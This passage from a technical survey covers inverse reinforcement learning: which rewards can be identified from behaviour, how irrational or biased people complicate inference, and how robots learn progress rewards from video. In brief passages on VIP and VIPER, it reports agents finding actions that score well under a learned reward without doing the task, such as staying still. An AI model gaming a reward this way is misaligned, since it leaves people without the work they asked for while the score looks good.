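Suppose the kitchen has two doors. The left one leads to the table, and the right one leads to a garage with no food and no way back that evening. An algorithm that stores rewards by state and action might learn a reward of 0.8 for taking the left door from the kitchen, 0 for taking the right door and 0.2 for eating. Then a builder swaps the two rooms. The left door still earns 0.8, though it now leads to the garage, while the right door and the meal together earn 0.2. A robot with this reward goes to the garage because the learned reward depends on the old floor plan.

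If the reward also depends on the next state, the robot earns the 0.8 for arriving at the table, whichever door it uses. It then earns 0.8 and 0.2 by taking the right door and nothing by taking the left, and it gets its dinner. Shaping in this form is harmless under any dynamics, meaning any rules for how actions lead from one state to the next.

Fu and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, a reward that depends only on the state and so can't refer to doors. They prove that their method recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the world is deterministic and meets a further condition. They also prove that a learned reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right policy under all dynamics. LeCun's intrinsic cost fits this restriction, since it scores only the discomfort of a state. A cost for the effort of cooking fits only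 if the state includes how tired the woman is.

The further condition is that the agent's choices connect the states. Cao and colleagues found Fu and colleagues' statement of this condition too imprecise and corrected it. Two states are linked if, from some common state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. Chains of these links must join all the states. The condition fails, for example, if a life alternates strictly between one waking step and one sleeping step. An analyst can then add a constant c to the reward of every waking state and subtract c/γ from that of every sleeping state without changing any choice, so the analyst can't tell from behaviour whether the days or the nights are pleasant.

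### What different records leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue what remains unknown with unlimited data of various kinds. They allow the reward to depend on the next state, and for noisy choices they assume that the observer knows the temperature. Some of their results are as follows:

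| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Recordings of an optimal agent | The same, plus nearly everything about states it never visits |
| Choice probabilities of a noisily rational agent | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting points, and steps the agent can never reach |
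| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of history | Only the rewards of steps that cannot happen |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much because they include comparing a single step with nothing. If the woman could say how often she would prefer just walking to the table over no event, a choice she never faces in ordinary behaviour, her answers would distinguish a reward of 0.8 from a reward of 0.

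Skalse and colleagues then ask which uses of a learned reward each kind of ambiguity still allows. Recordings of optimal behaviour leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source does, but they are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

Using an inferred reward in a new environment is much less safe. Suppose an old toaster burns half the toast. A reward of 1 for either result and a reward of 2 for good toast and 0 for burnt toast both average 1, so they predict the same use of the toaster. With a new toaster that succeeds 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value under the new ones.

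An algorithm that lets the reward depend on outcomes may assign meaningless rewards to outcomes that never occurred. If it ignores outcomes, the reward it learns may include features of the environment where the behaviour was recorded. Making the reward depend only on states avoids both problems, but only if the person's real reward has that form.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

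Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity is the choice of units and zero point, which no experiment can remove. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because behaviour in one environment doesn't distinguish between all candidate rewards. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is worth something too. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, so y must be worth something.

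An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments. After finding the best and worst states, they would offer the agent a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between those two. If the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the agent refuses a 50% chance of the best state but accepts a 75% chance. Each offer halves the range of values the state could have, and one experiment can test many states at once. The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε.

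Amin and Singh also tried the more realistic case in which the experimenter can only build walls. One of the grid's 100 squares was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. With a single maze, even the best result had an error of more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes that an algorithm chose to be informative, the error was 0.27. After 25 random mazes, it was 0.97 at best and seemed to have stopped falling.

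Cao and colleagues prove that observing a noisily rational agent in two environments can be enough to determine its reward up to a constant, or to show that no single reward fits both sets of behaviour. The agent must have the same reward in both environments, and the effects of its actions must differ enough between them. Two discount rates can serve instead of two environments. Suppose a snack in the kitchen gives a reward of 0.7 at once and ends the evening. A patient woman, with γ at 1, goes to the table whether the rewards there are 0 then 1 (the original reward) or 0.8 then 0.2 (the shaped reward). With γ at 0.5, the meal is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the original reward, so she takes the snack. Under the shaped reward it is worth 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so she still goes to the table. An observer could therefore tell which of the two rewards is right by watching an impatient person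 with the same tastes.

Changing the environment would not settle the reward in the same way. Cao and colleagues' theorem is about rewards that depend on the state and action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the shaped version produces the same behaviour as the original in every environment, as long as the discount rate stays the same. People also may not discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, if they don't, two rewards can produce identical behaviour and still call for different policies in a machine that discounts exponentially.

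The latest work is about how to choose the environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated sets of ten small worlds, learned a reward from 100 demonstrations, and measured how much reward the resulting policy lost in the worst of 1,000 new worlds. When the ten worlds were all about equally different from each other, the loss was 0.18 with demonstrations in one world and 0.03 with demonstrations rotating through all ten. Rotating helped much less when some worlds were near duplicates and others were unusual. The loss was then 0.24 with one world, 0.20 with rotation, and 0.13 when the algorithm chose the most informative world each time.

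In the maze experiments, the algorithm often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. An agent that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that it is indifferent between the squares it can reach.

### Surprises over many tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that can't choose its tasks. The person's reward has an unknown part θ, which is the same in every task, and a known part for the task at hand, such as parking the car. In each task the machine proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the person's best by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what to do.

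The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every θ still possible, and acts as if the centre were the truth. Each surprise rules out the half in which the demonstration would look worse than the machine's own plan. The machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from its centre. With d unknown numbers between −1 and 1, the total number of surprises is at most

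2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For ten unknown numbers (d = 10) and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 surprises, however many tasks there are and whoever picks them. Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid by at least 4%. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, the worst-case number of surprises grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε).

This guarantees much about the machine's behaviour but little about how well it learns θ. If every task is the same, the machine copies the first demonstration, never surprises the person again, and learns nothing more about the reward. θ is certain to be known to within ε only when there is no possible task on which the machine could surprise the person. The known part of the reward helps by supplying a unit, so only the zero point is left open.

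Amin and colleagues call θ intrinsic to the person because it doesn't vary between tasks. Their examples are health, financial well-being, obeying the law and courtesy to pedestrians. At least the last three are learned, so a machine that found θ exactly would still have to separate the innate part from the learned part.

### Records of ordinary life

Everyday life varies the environment, as when a fridge breaks down, a factory closes or a family moves to a colder country, but the theorems assume that the reward stays the same. That is plausible for hunger and pain, but less so for learned values, which a new country may alter. Pooling records from many people raises the same problem. Two strangers on different continents probably share most of their innate reward, so their lives could serve as two environments, but they have learned to want different things. An algorithm that assumes one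 common reward may find none that fits both people, or may mix their learned tastes into its estimate of the innate reward.

Most recordings also repeat each other. A thousand breakfasts in the same kitchen give a very good estimate of how someone has breakfast, but they rule out no more reward functions than the first hundred did, much like the random mazes that stopped being useful.

The better people are at avoiding a kind of pain, the less their behaviour shows about how bad it is. People in home videos almost never keep a hand on a hot stove, and perfectly rational people would do so even less often. Skalse and colleagues' result for unvisited states applies here. The recordings show that a burn is worse than what people did instead, but a reward of −10 for a burn fits them as well as −10,000 does.

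Choices that involve risk can narrow this down. If the woman reaches across a hot pan to save a sauce worth 1 point, and the chance of a burn is 1 in 1,000, then a burn lowers her reward by at most 1,000 points. If she refuses when the chance is 1 in 100, a burn lowers it by at least 100. These are naturally occurring versions of Amin and Singh's gambles, but the observer has to know the odds and what the sauce is worth to her, which a camera doesn't record.

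A robot would also face situations that no person has been in, which might include running on a battery, never sleeping, or restoring its memory from a backup. Villin and colleagues prove that the possible loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the old ones tested, so more recordings from the old environments do not reduce it.

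## What happens when the people being observed are not rational?

A man on a diet eats cake on 90 evenings out of 100 and fruit on the other 10. A friend who wants to help him could bring more cake, hide the cake or leave him alone, and the right choice depends on what the man wants.

If he is noisily rational with a temperature of 1, odds of nine to one mean that cake is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than fruit, so the friend should bring cake. But if he tends to pick the worse option, following the same formula with a minus sign in front of the reward, then fruit is worth about 2.2 more than cake, and the friend should hide the cake. If he eats out of habit, regardless of what he would enjoy, his choices are no evidence about his reward. All three accounts give cake a probability of 90%, so observing another thousand evenings would not favour any of them.

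### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy, with all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, so a pair is compatible with the evidence if

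p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it is given.

More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Amin and Singh could learn about a second rewarding square by moving the walls of a maze, but only because their agent was sure to take the best route each time. Someone of unknown rationality may take a bad route in the new maze.

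Armstrong and Mindermann identify three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. They assume that a policy assigns one action to each state, so the dieter's state has to include whatever makes him choose fruit on ten of the evenings.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the dieter |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He eats out of habit and wants nothing |
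| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | He wanted cake on exactly the evenings when he ate it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Every evening he does what he likes least |

A helper who picks the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. A policy's *regret* is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose each dessert is worth between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to serve a dessert worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a regret of 2. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever dessert is the good one, and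 any other rule does worse in one of the two cases.

### The simplicity argument

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler theories, as scientists do when many fit the data, doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity K of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Take any compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest one. A short extra instruction applies p to R, which gives the policy π. Another short instruction turns π into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores the reward and then setting the reward to zero. So

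K(habit, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions and doesn't depend on the person. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are always within c of the simplest pair. The proof needs a programming language that can express these instructions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol 0, but that would be cheating.

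A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward. Any pair of planner and reward, including the correct one, has a counterpart with the opposite reward and a planner that minimises where the original maximises. The two pairs are about equally long as programs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much either, because the habit pair runs as fast as the policy itself.

These results are proved, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person,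 so a reasonable pair depends on choices that the policy doesn't determine. They add that nobody has found a simple method despite centuries of trying.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is complicated too, and a complicated planner and reward might still be the shortest way to generate it. The habit pair would then have to contain the reasonable pair, making it slightly longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so 20 extra bits would make the habit pair about a million times less likely. The same reasoning would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could propose an empty initial universe and a single "law" that lists every event in history, and this would be nearly as short as the shortest true theory. Simplicity might therefore still rule out the habit and greedy pairs, but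 it gives little or no reason to prefer the correct reward to its opposite.

The proof also doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine learning uses in practice, according to Rohin Shah's note introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument. Shah thinks those penalties would probably fail as well.

### Normative assumptions

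People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* are about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

It is unclear how many such assumptions a machine would need. A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this choice alone was enough to discard the reversed reward and the constant one, and that a few more tests like it might be enough. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong reward is easy to rule out, but that a great many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one. He thought adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to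 writing the right reward by hand.

Inferring an intrinsic cost is partly a factual problem. Whether a dieter "really" wants cake depends on which of his wishes should count, but whether sugar triggers an innate reward is a question about his brain, which evidence from outside his behaviour could in principle answer. In one way, though, an innate reward is harder to infer than an adult preference, because the planner that connects it to behaviour has to include everything the person has learned. For example, a planner that connects innate rewards for food and warmth to a man's Saturday shifts in a warehouse has to include his upbringing and an economy that pays wages.

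### Biases with names

If psychologists know which errors people make, programmers can write those errors into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats errors as random noise may predict the smoking very well and still get this person's values wrong.

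Their planner allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k at 1 per day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, because the two count as $3.44 and $3.23. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the smaller one becomes available.

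The dieter may be like this. Suppose that cake gives him 3 points when he eats it and takes away 4 an hour later, that fruit gives him 0, and that k is 1 per hour. At the table, cake is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1, so he eats it. Six hours earlier it was worth 3/7 − 4/8, or about −0.07, so he would have chosen fruit. The friend can't discover this from the evenings alone, but a lunchtime shopping trip on which he buys only fruit would be good evidence.

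Evans and colleagues used the same sort of clue. Their simulated agents walk around a small map with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. A "naive" agent heads for the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The program calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise is. In one test, the agent ate doughnuts in two episodes out of three and took the long route to the café in the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

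Evans and colleagues also showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. This is only modest support, because they were almost evenly divided. The method covers only the biases that someone has thought to include.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing the biases in advance. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If an algorithm attributes this to the wrong bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

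The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. An algorithm can run it in reverse to find the rewards that would explain a policy. The data came from 8,000 small mazes and from simulated demonstrators, some of them short-sighted or overconfident.

They had to assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes. This wasn't enough, since someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R behave identically in every maze. So they added one of two further assumptions. One was that the true rewards were known for 7,000 of the mazes. The other was that demonstrators are nearly optimal, so they trained the network on optimal behaviour before adjusting it to the data. The table gives the reward that an optimal planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum, averaged over 12 types of demonstrator. It also shows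 how often each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed.

| Planner | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, with 7,000 known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without either extra assumption, the network predicted behaviour best but its rewards were nearly worthless, so an engineer who checked only the predictions would have chosen this version.

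Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but neural networks plan imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal and the algorithm used an exact planner, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks could change that. The need for extra assumptions would remain, and nobody has thousands of recordings of people whose innate reward is already known.

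*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes a compromise in which the analyst fixes some parts of the planner and reward and learns the rest. For example, the analyst could fix what a doctor ought to be aiming for and estimate how biased the doctor's beliefs are. This is useful for studying biases, but when the goal is to learn an intrinsic cost, the reward is the unknown part, so the analyst would have to fix most of the planner instead.

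### Limited planning

Many failures come from not thinking far enough ahead. In an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, an 18-month-old watched a man with his arms full of books bump into a closed cabinet, inferred his goal from the failed attempt, and went over and opened the doors for him.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a planner that fails in this way. It searches for a plan until a randomly chosen budget runs out, carries out the partial plan and then searches again. The observer's algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After every new action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, drops unlikely ones and extends the plans that have run out. In one example, an agent trying to reach a blue gem uses its only key to get closer, not realising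 that it should first have collected two more keys. The agent can no longer reach the gem, but the algorithm still infers that the gem was its goal.

MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* reports that the method inferred goals correctly 75% of the time and ran 20 to 150 times faster than Bayesian IRL. It is faster partly because the observer doesn't have to plan further ahead than the agent does.

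These were small puzzles with a fixed list of possible goals, and the list contains a normative assumption. If it had included "run out of keys", the failed attempt would have looked like a success. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the fixed list with goals generated from the observed actions. For example, when an agent is spelling a word with lettered blocks and puts "i" on top of "n", the algorithm proposes "pink". The goals must still be words, which is reasonable in a spelling game, but it is harder to say what the corresponding restriction would be for innate rewards.

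### How errors in the planner affect the reward

Any model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about how much this matters. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

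When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, the result is discouraging. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. But this person is very contrived, because they depart from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

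The encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming that a person's choices respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where c is a constant that depends on how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

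Hong and colleagues tested this on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers replaced a near-optimal model of the players with one that imitated them.

In this experiment the unknown reward was a single number, and the theorem assumes that the data single out one reward function. When the data fit several reward functions, mistakes about how people choose matter more. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a method that assumes people act optimally is not robust to any error in that assumption, while one that assumes noisy rationality is robust to many kinds. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification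 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming noisy rationality still gives a reward with the right optimal behaviour if the best action is always the one the person takes most often. A dieter who would be better off with fruit but eats cake nine times out of ten doesn't meet this condition.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that an error in the temperature is harmless in this sense, since it changes the size of the gap between cake and fruit but not which is better. But none of the standard models is robust to even a small error in the discount rate. These models predict the same behaviour for a reward and its shaped versions, and shaping that doesn't affect the best behaviour at one discount rate can change it at another. So an observer who is slightly wrong about how patient people are is not guaranteed to infer a good reward.

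### Informative mistakes

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer who knows how someone goes wrong can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In the dessert example, a rational person who prefers cake always takes it, whether it is slightly better than fruit or far better, so the observer can't tell how large the gap is. If the person is noisy and takes cake 90% of the time, an observer who knows the temperature can infer that the gap is 2.2.

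Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, but those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared about it enough. With four possible rewards, an observer who knew the planning horizon got about half of the available information about the reward from the short-sighted driver and almost none from the far-sighted one. Chan and colleagues also tested several biases in small random worlds. All of them except a bias in how people weigh gains and losses could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

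The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model of how people plan. When the algorithm treated biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its starting guess. It often did better than this when it was given the type of bias, even without its strength.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. Anyone choosing a planner for learning an intrinsic cost has the same problem. They can test whether the planner predicts what people do, but in Shah and colleagues' work, the planner that predicted best produced nearly useless rewards.

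Another option is to change how people express their preferences instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can be led to express preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes. This could help when volunteers are teaching a machine, but not with old home videos, because the people in them have already acted.

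## What reward can be learned from video of people?

Suppose a fixed camera records the hungry woman's kitchen for a year. The video would show her dealing with hunger, tiredness and hot pans thousands of times, but an IRL algorithm couldn't use it directly because video lacks much of what the algorithm needs.

Video of people contains no actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "demonstrations" for records that include both states and the actions taken in them, and "observations" for records of states alone. Video supplies observations at best. If a woman is filmed cooking, the video shows onions landing in a pan, but not the muscle commands behind the movement, her hunger or the alternatives she considered. If she thought about ordering a pizza and decided against it, that would be good evidence about how much she minds cooking, but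 the video doesn't show it.

The learner may also have a different body from the person in the video. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person scoops up all five at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. A reward for moving like the person would be of little use to the robot.

Roboticists have mostly responded by trying to learn a measure of how well a task is going, which is easier than learning the person's motives. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that IRL searches for rewards that explain behaviour, whereas progress models directly score how complete a task is.

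### Distance to a goal image

A neural network can turn an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The distance between two embeddings measures how much the images differ in the features the network has learned to represent. If the distance to an image of the finished task shrinks as the task proceeds, the decrease can serve as a reward.

XIRL learns such embeddings from videos of different agents doing the same task. The algorithm picks a frame from one video, say frame 40, and finds the closest match in a second video. It then looks for the closest match to that one back in the first video. If it ends up at frame 43, the penalty is (43 − 40)² = 9. To keep the penalty low, the network has to represent the stage of the task, which the videos have in common, and ignore the shape of the body. The goal g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and the reward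 is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the current image and κ is the average distance from the first frame to the goal. With κ at 5, distances of 5, 4 and 2 at successive moments give rewards of −5, −3.2 and −0.8. Zakka and colleagues found that the learned reward also worked for bodies not in the training videos. In one test, they used a reward learned from video of people to train a simulated robot arm to push an object.

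XIRL needs many videos of one task, all of them successful. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, dropped this requirement. They trained their network, VIP, on Ego4D, a large collection of video of people's everyday activities. A user then gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and the reward for each step is the fall in distance to it:

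r = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖

Here o is the present image, o′ the next one and g the goal image. Successive distances of 5, 4 and 2 from the goal now give rewards of 1 and 2, because each reward is the drop in distance. This reward, which was not trained on robot data, let a standard planner solve about 30% of the test tasks, and about 45% with more computing time. With other visual networks, more computing time made the results worse, because the planner found actions that scored well without doing the task.

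Everyday video isn't labelled with goals, so VIP's training takes any stretch of any video and treats the last frame as the goal. Every earlier frame has a reward of −1, so the network learns roughly how many steps are left. If a stretch ends as the woman burns her hand, the burn is the goal, and reaching for the pan counts as progress. This is a sensible way to learn how long things take, but the training never distinguishes outcomes people want from outcomes they dread.

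Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, which is 3 in the example. Shaping rewards add up in the same way, and Ma and colleagues describe their reward as a plain distance plus a shaping term. Without discounting, the robot's total depends only on how closely the last image resembles the picture that the user supplied.

### The probability of the next frame

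*VIPER*, the method of Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, does without a goal image. A model learns to predict the next frame of expert videos. The researchers then freeze it and reward an agent for behaviour that the model predicts:

r = ln p(next frame | frames so far)

A frame with a probability of 0.5 gets a reward of −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets −4.6. Language models compute the same quantity, the log-probability, for text.

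VIPER's reward resembles the one in maximum entropy IRL, where a path's reward is also the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant. Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that could explain a noisily rational agent. If each action leads with certainty to its own next frame, setting the temperature to 1 and the value of every state to zero in this formula gives VIPER's reward. Nothing in a video shows that all states have equal value, so VIPER's reward is just one of the infinitely many that fit.

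An agent that only maximised this reward would behave atypically. Escontrela and colleagues compare it to tossing a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A typical run of 1,000 tosses has about 600 heads, but the single most probable run is 1,000 heads, which practically never happens. They therefore add an exploration bonus to keep the agent's behaviour varied. In tasks with a robot arm, the model gave high probabilities to videos in which nothing moved, because successive frames barely differed. The agents therefore learned to stay nearly still. Using only every fourth frame helped. In Pong, the expert in the training videos never conceded a point, so the agent's play became erratic as soon as its opponent scored. Hiding the scoreboard during training made the agent's play steadier.

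VIPER came close to expert performance on many of its 28 tasks, but no people appeared in the videos. The experts were motion-planning programs and agents that the researchers had trained on the true reward. The researchers supplied the goal by choosing videos of experts. With film of ordinary life, the same formula would reward whatever is common, so sitting on a sofa would score higher than a wedding. With film from a hospital ward, where wincing is common, an agent would earn reward for situations in which people wince.

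### Asking a model how complete the task is

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced generative value learning (GVL), a way to use such a model to judge progress on a task. GVL gives the model a description of the task and the frames of a video, and prompts it to estimate how complete the task is in each frame. If the frames are in order, the model can produce steadily rising numbers without using the images, so GVL shuffles the frames and tells the model only which one came first, as a starting point. *TOPReward* (2026) prompts the model to judge whether the video completes the task, and computes the score from the model's probability for the word "true" instead of from its written answer.

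Neither method involves training on robot tasks, and later researchers found both rather weak. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently the scores rise over the course of successful videos from unfamiliar scenes, with 1 being a perfect correlation. GVL reached 0.21 with GPT-5 mini, and TOPReward reached 0.40 with a smaller open model.

Training a model specifically to give rewards works much better. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 45,072 examples, each a robot video with a score from 1 to 5. Most robot videos show successes, so they made failures by changing the instruction that went with a video, and by cutting some videos short. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot gets the top score if that was its task, partial credit if it should have put the pepper on a shelf, and the lowest score if it should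 have cleaned the pot. On 2,831 test episodes whose scores people had checked, the larger model was wrong by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with these rewards and counted successes in 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
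|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person watching | 75% | 90% |

On the drawer, the gap between the model and the person is only two trials.

Robometer learned from over a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot, including footage of people in their kitchens. For a successful video, the progress label rises evenly with time, so the fourth of eight frames counts as 50%. Failed attempts have no such label, so the model learns from them by comparing two videos and predicting which one does the task better. The main test used 976 videos from three institutions, showing human hands and five kinds of robot. Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time in successful videos, compared with 0.88 for RoboReward. Its ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts scored 0.64 on a scale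 from −1 to 1, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model. Without the comparisons between videos, it scored 0.31. In one real-world task, Liang and colleagues used Robometer's reward to raise a robot's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. RoboReward raised it to 55%.

But elapsed time is a poor measure of progress. If the woman stares into the fridge for ten minutes before she starts to cook, a label that rises with time counts the staring as progress. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yuheng* that a model could get a nearly perfect correlation on successful videos just by outputting the elapsed time. Researchers now also use labels that reflect what has happened. Wang and colleagues collected 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, and annotated the stages and mistakes. Their target score falls when the robot drops a bottle, for instance,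 and rises again as it recovers.

Liu and colleagues trained their model, Yuheng, on only 16,321 videos, in which AI models had scored the frames against a written rubric for each task. For a new task, the user supplies a few reference frames from one successful video and states how much progress each represents. The model estimates the probability πᵢ that the present frame matches reference frame i, and computes

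progress = Σ πᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the progress that the user assigned to that frame. Suppose the references are 0%, 20% and 100%, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Progress is then 0 + 16 + 10 = 26%.

The test covered 1,101 videos of 90 unfamiliar tasks, and in about 60% of the videos the attempt had not succeeded by the end. The average score in the table combines how often a model correctly orders two frames from one video, how often it correctly orders frames from two videos of the same task, and how often it gets the outcome right.

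| Model | Average score | Frame order, successful attempts | Frame order, unsuccessful attempts | Average error in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng (larger version) | 75.7% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 9.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 81.5% | 66.7% | 12.0 points |
| Robometer | 63.5% | 80.1% | 63.2% | 22.9 points |
| RoboReward (larger version) | 61.3% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 18.5 points |

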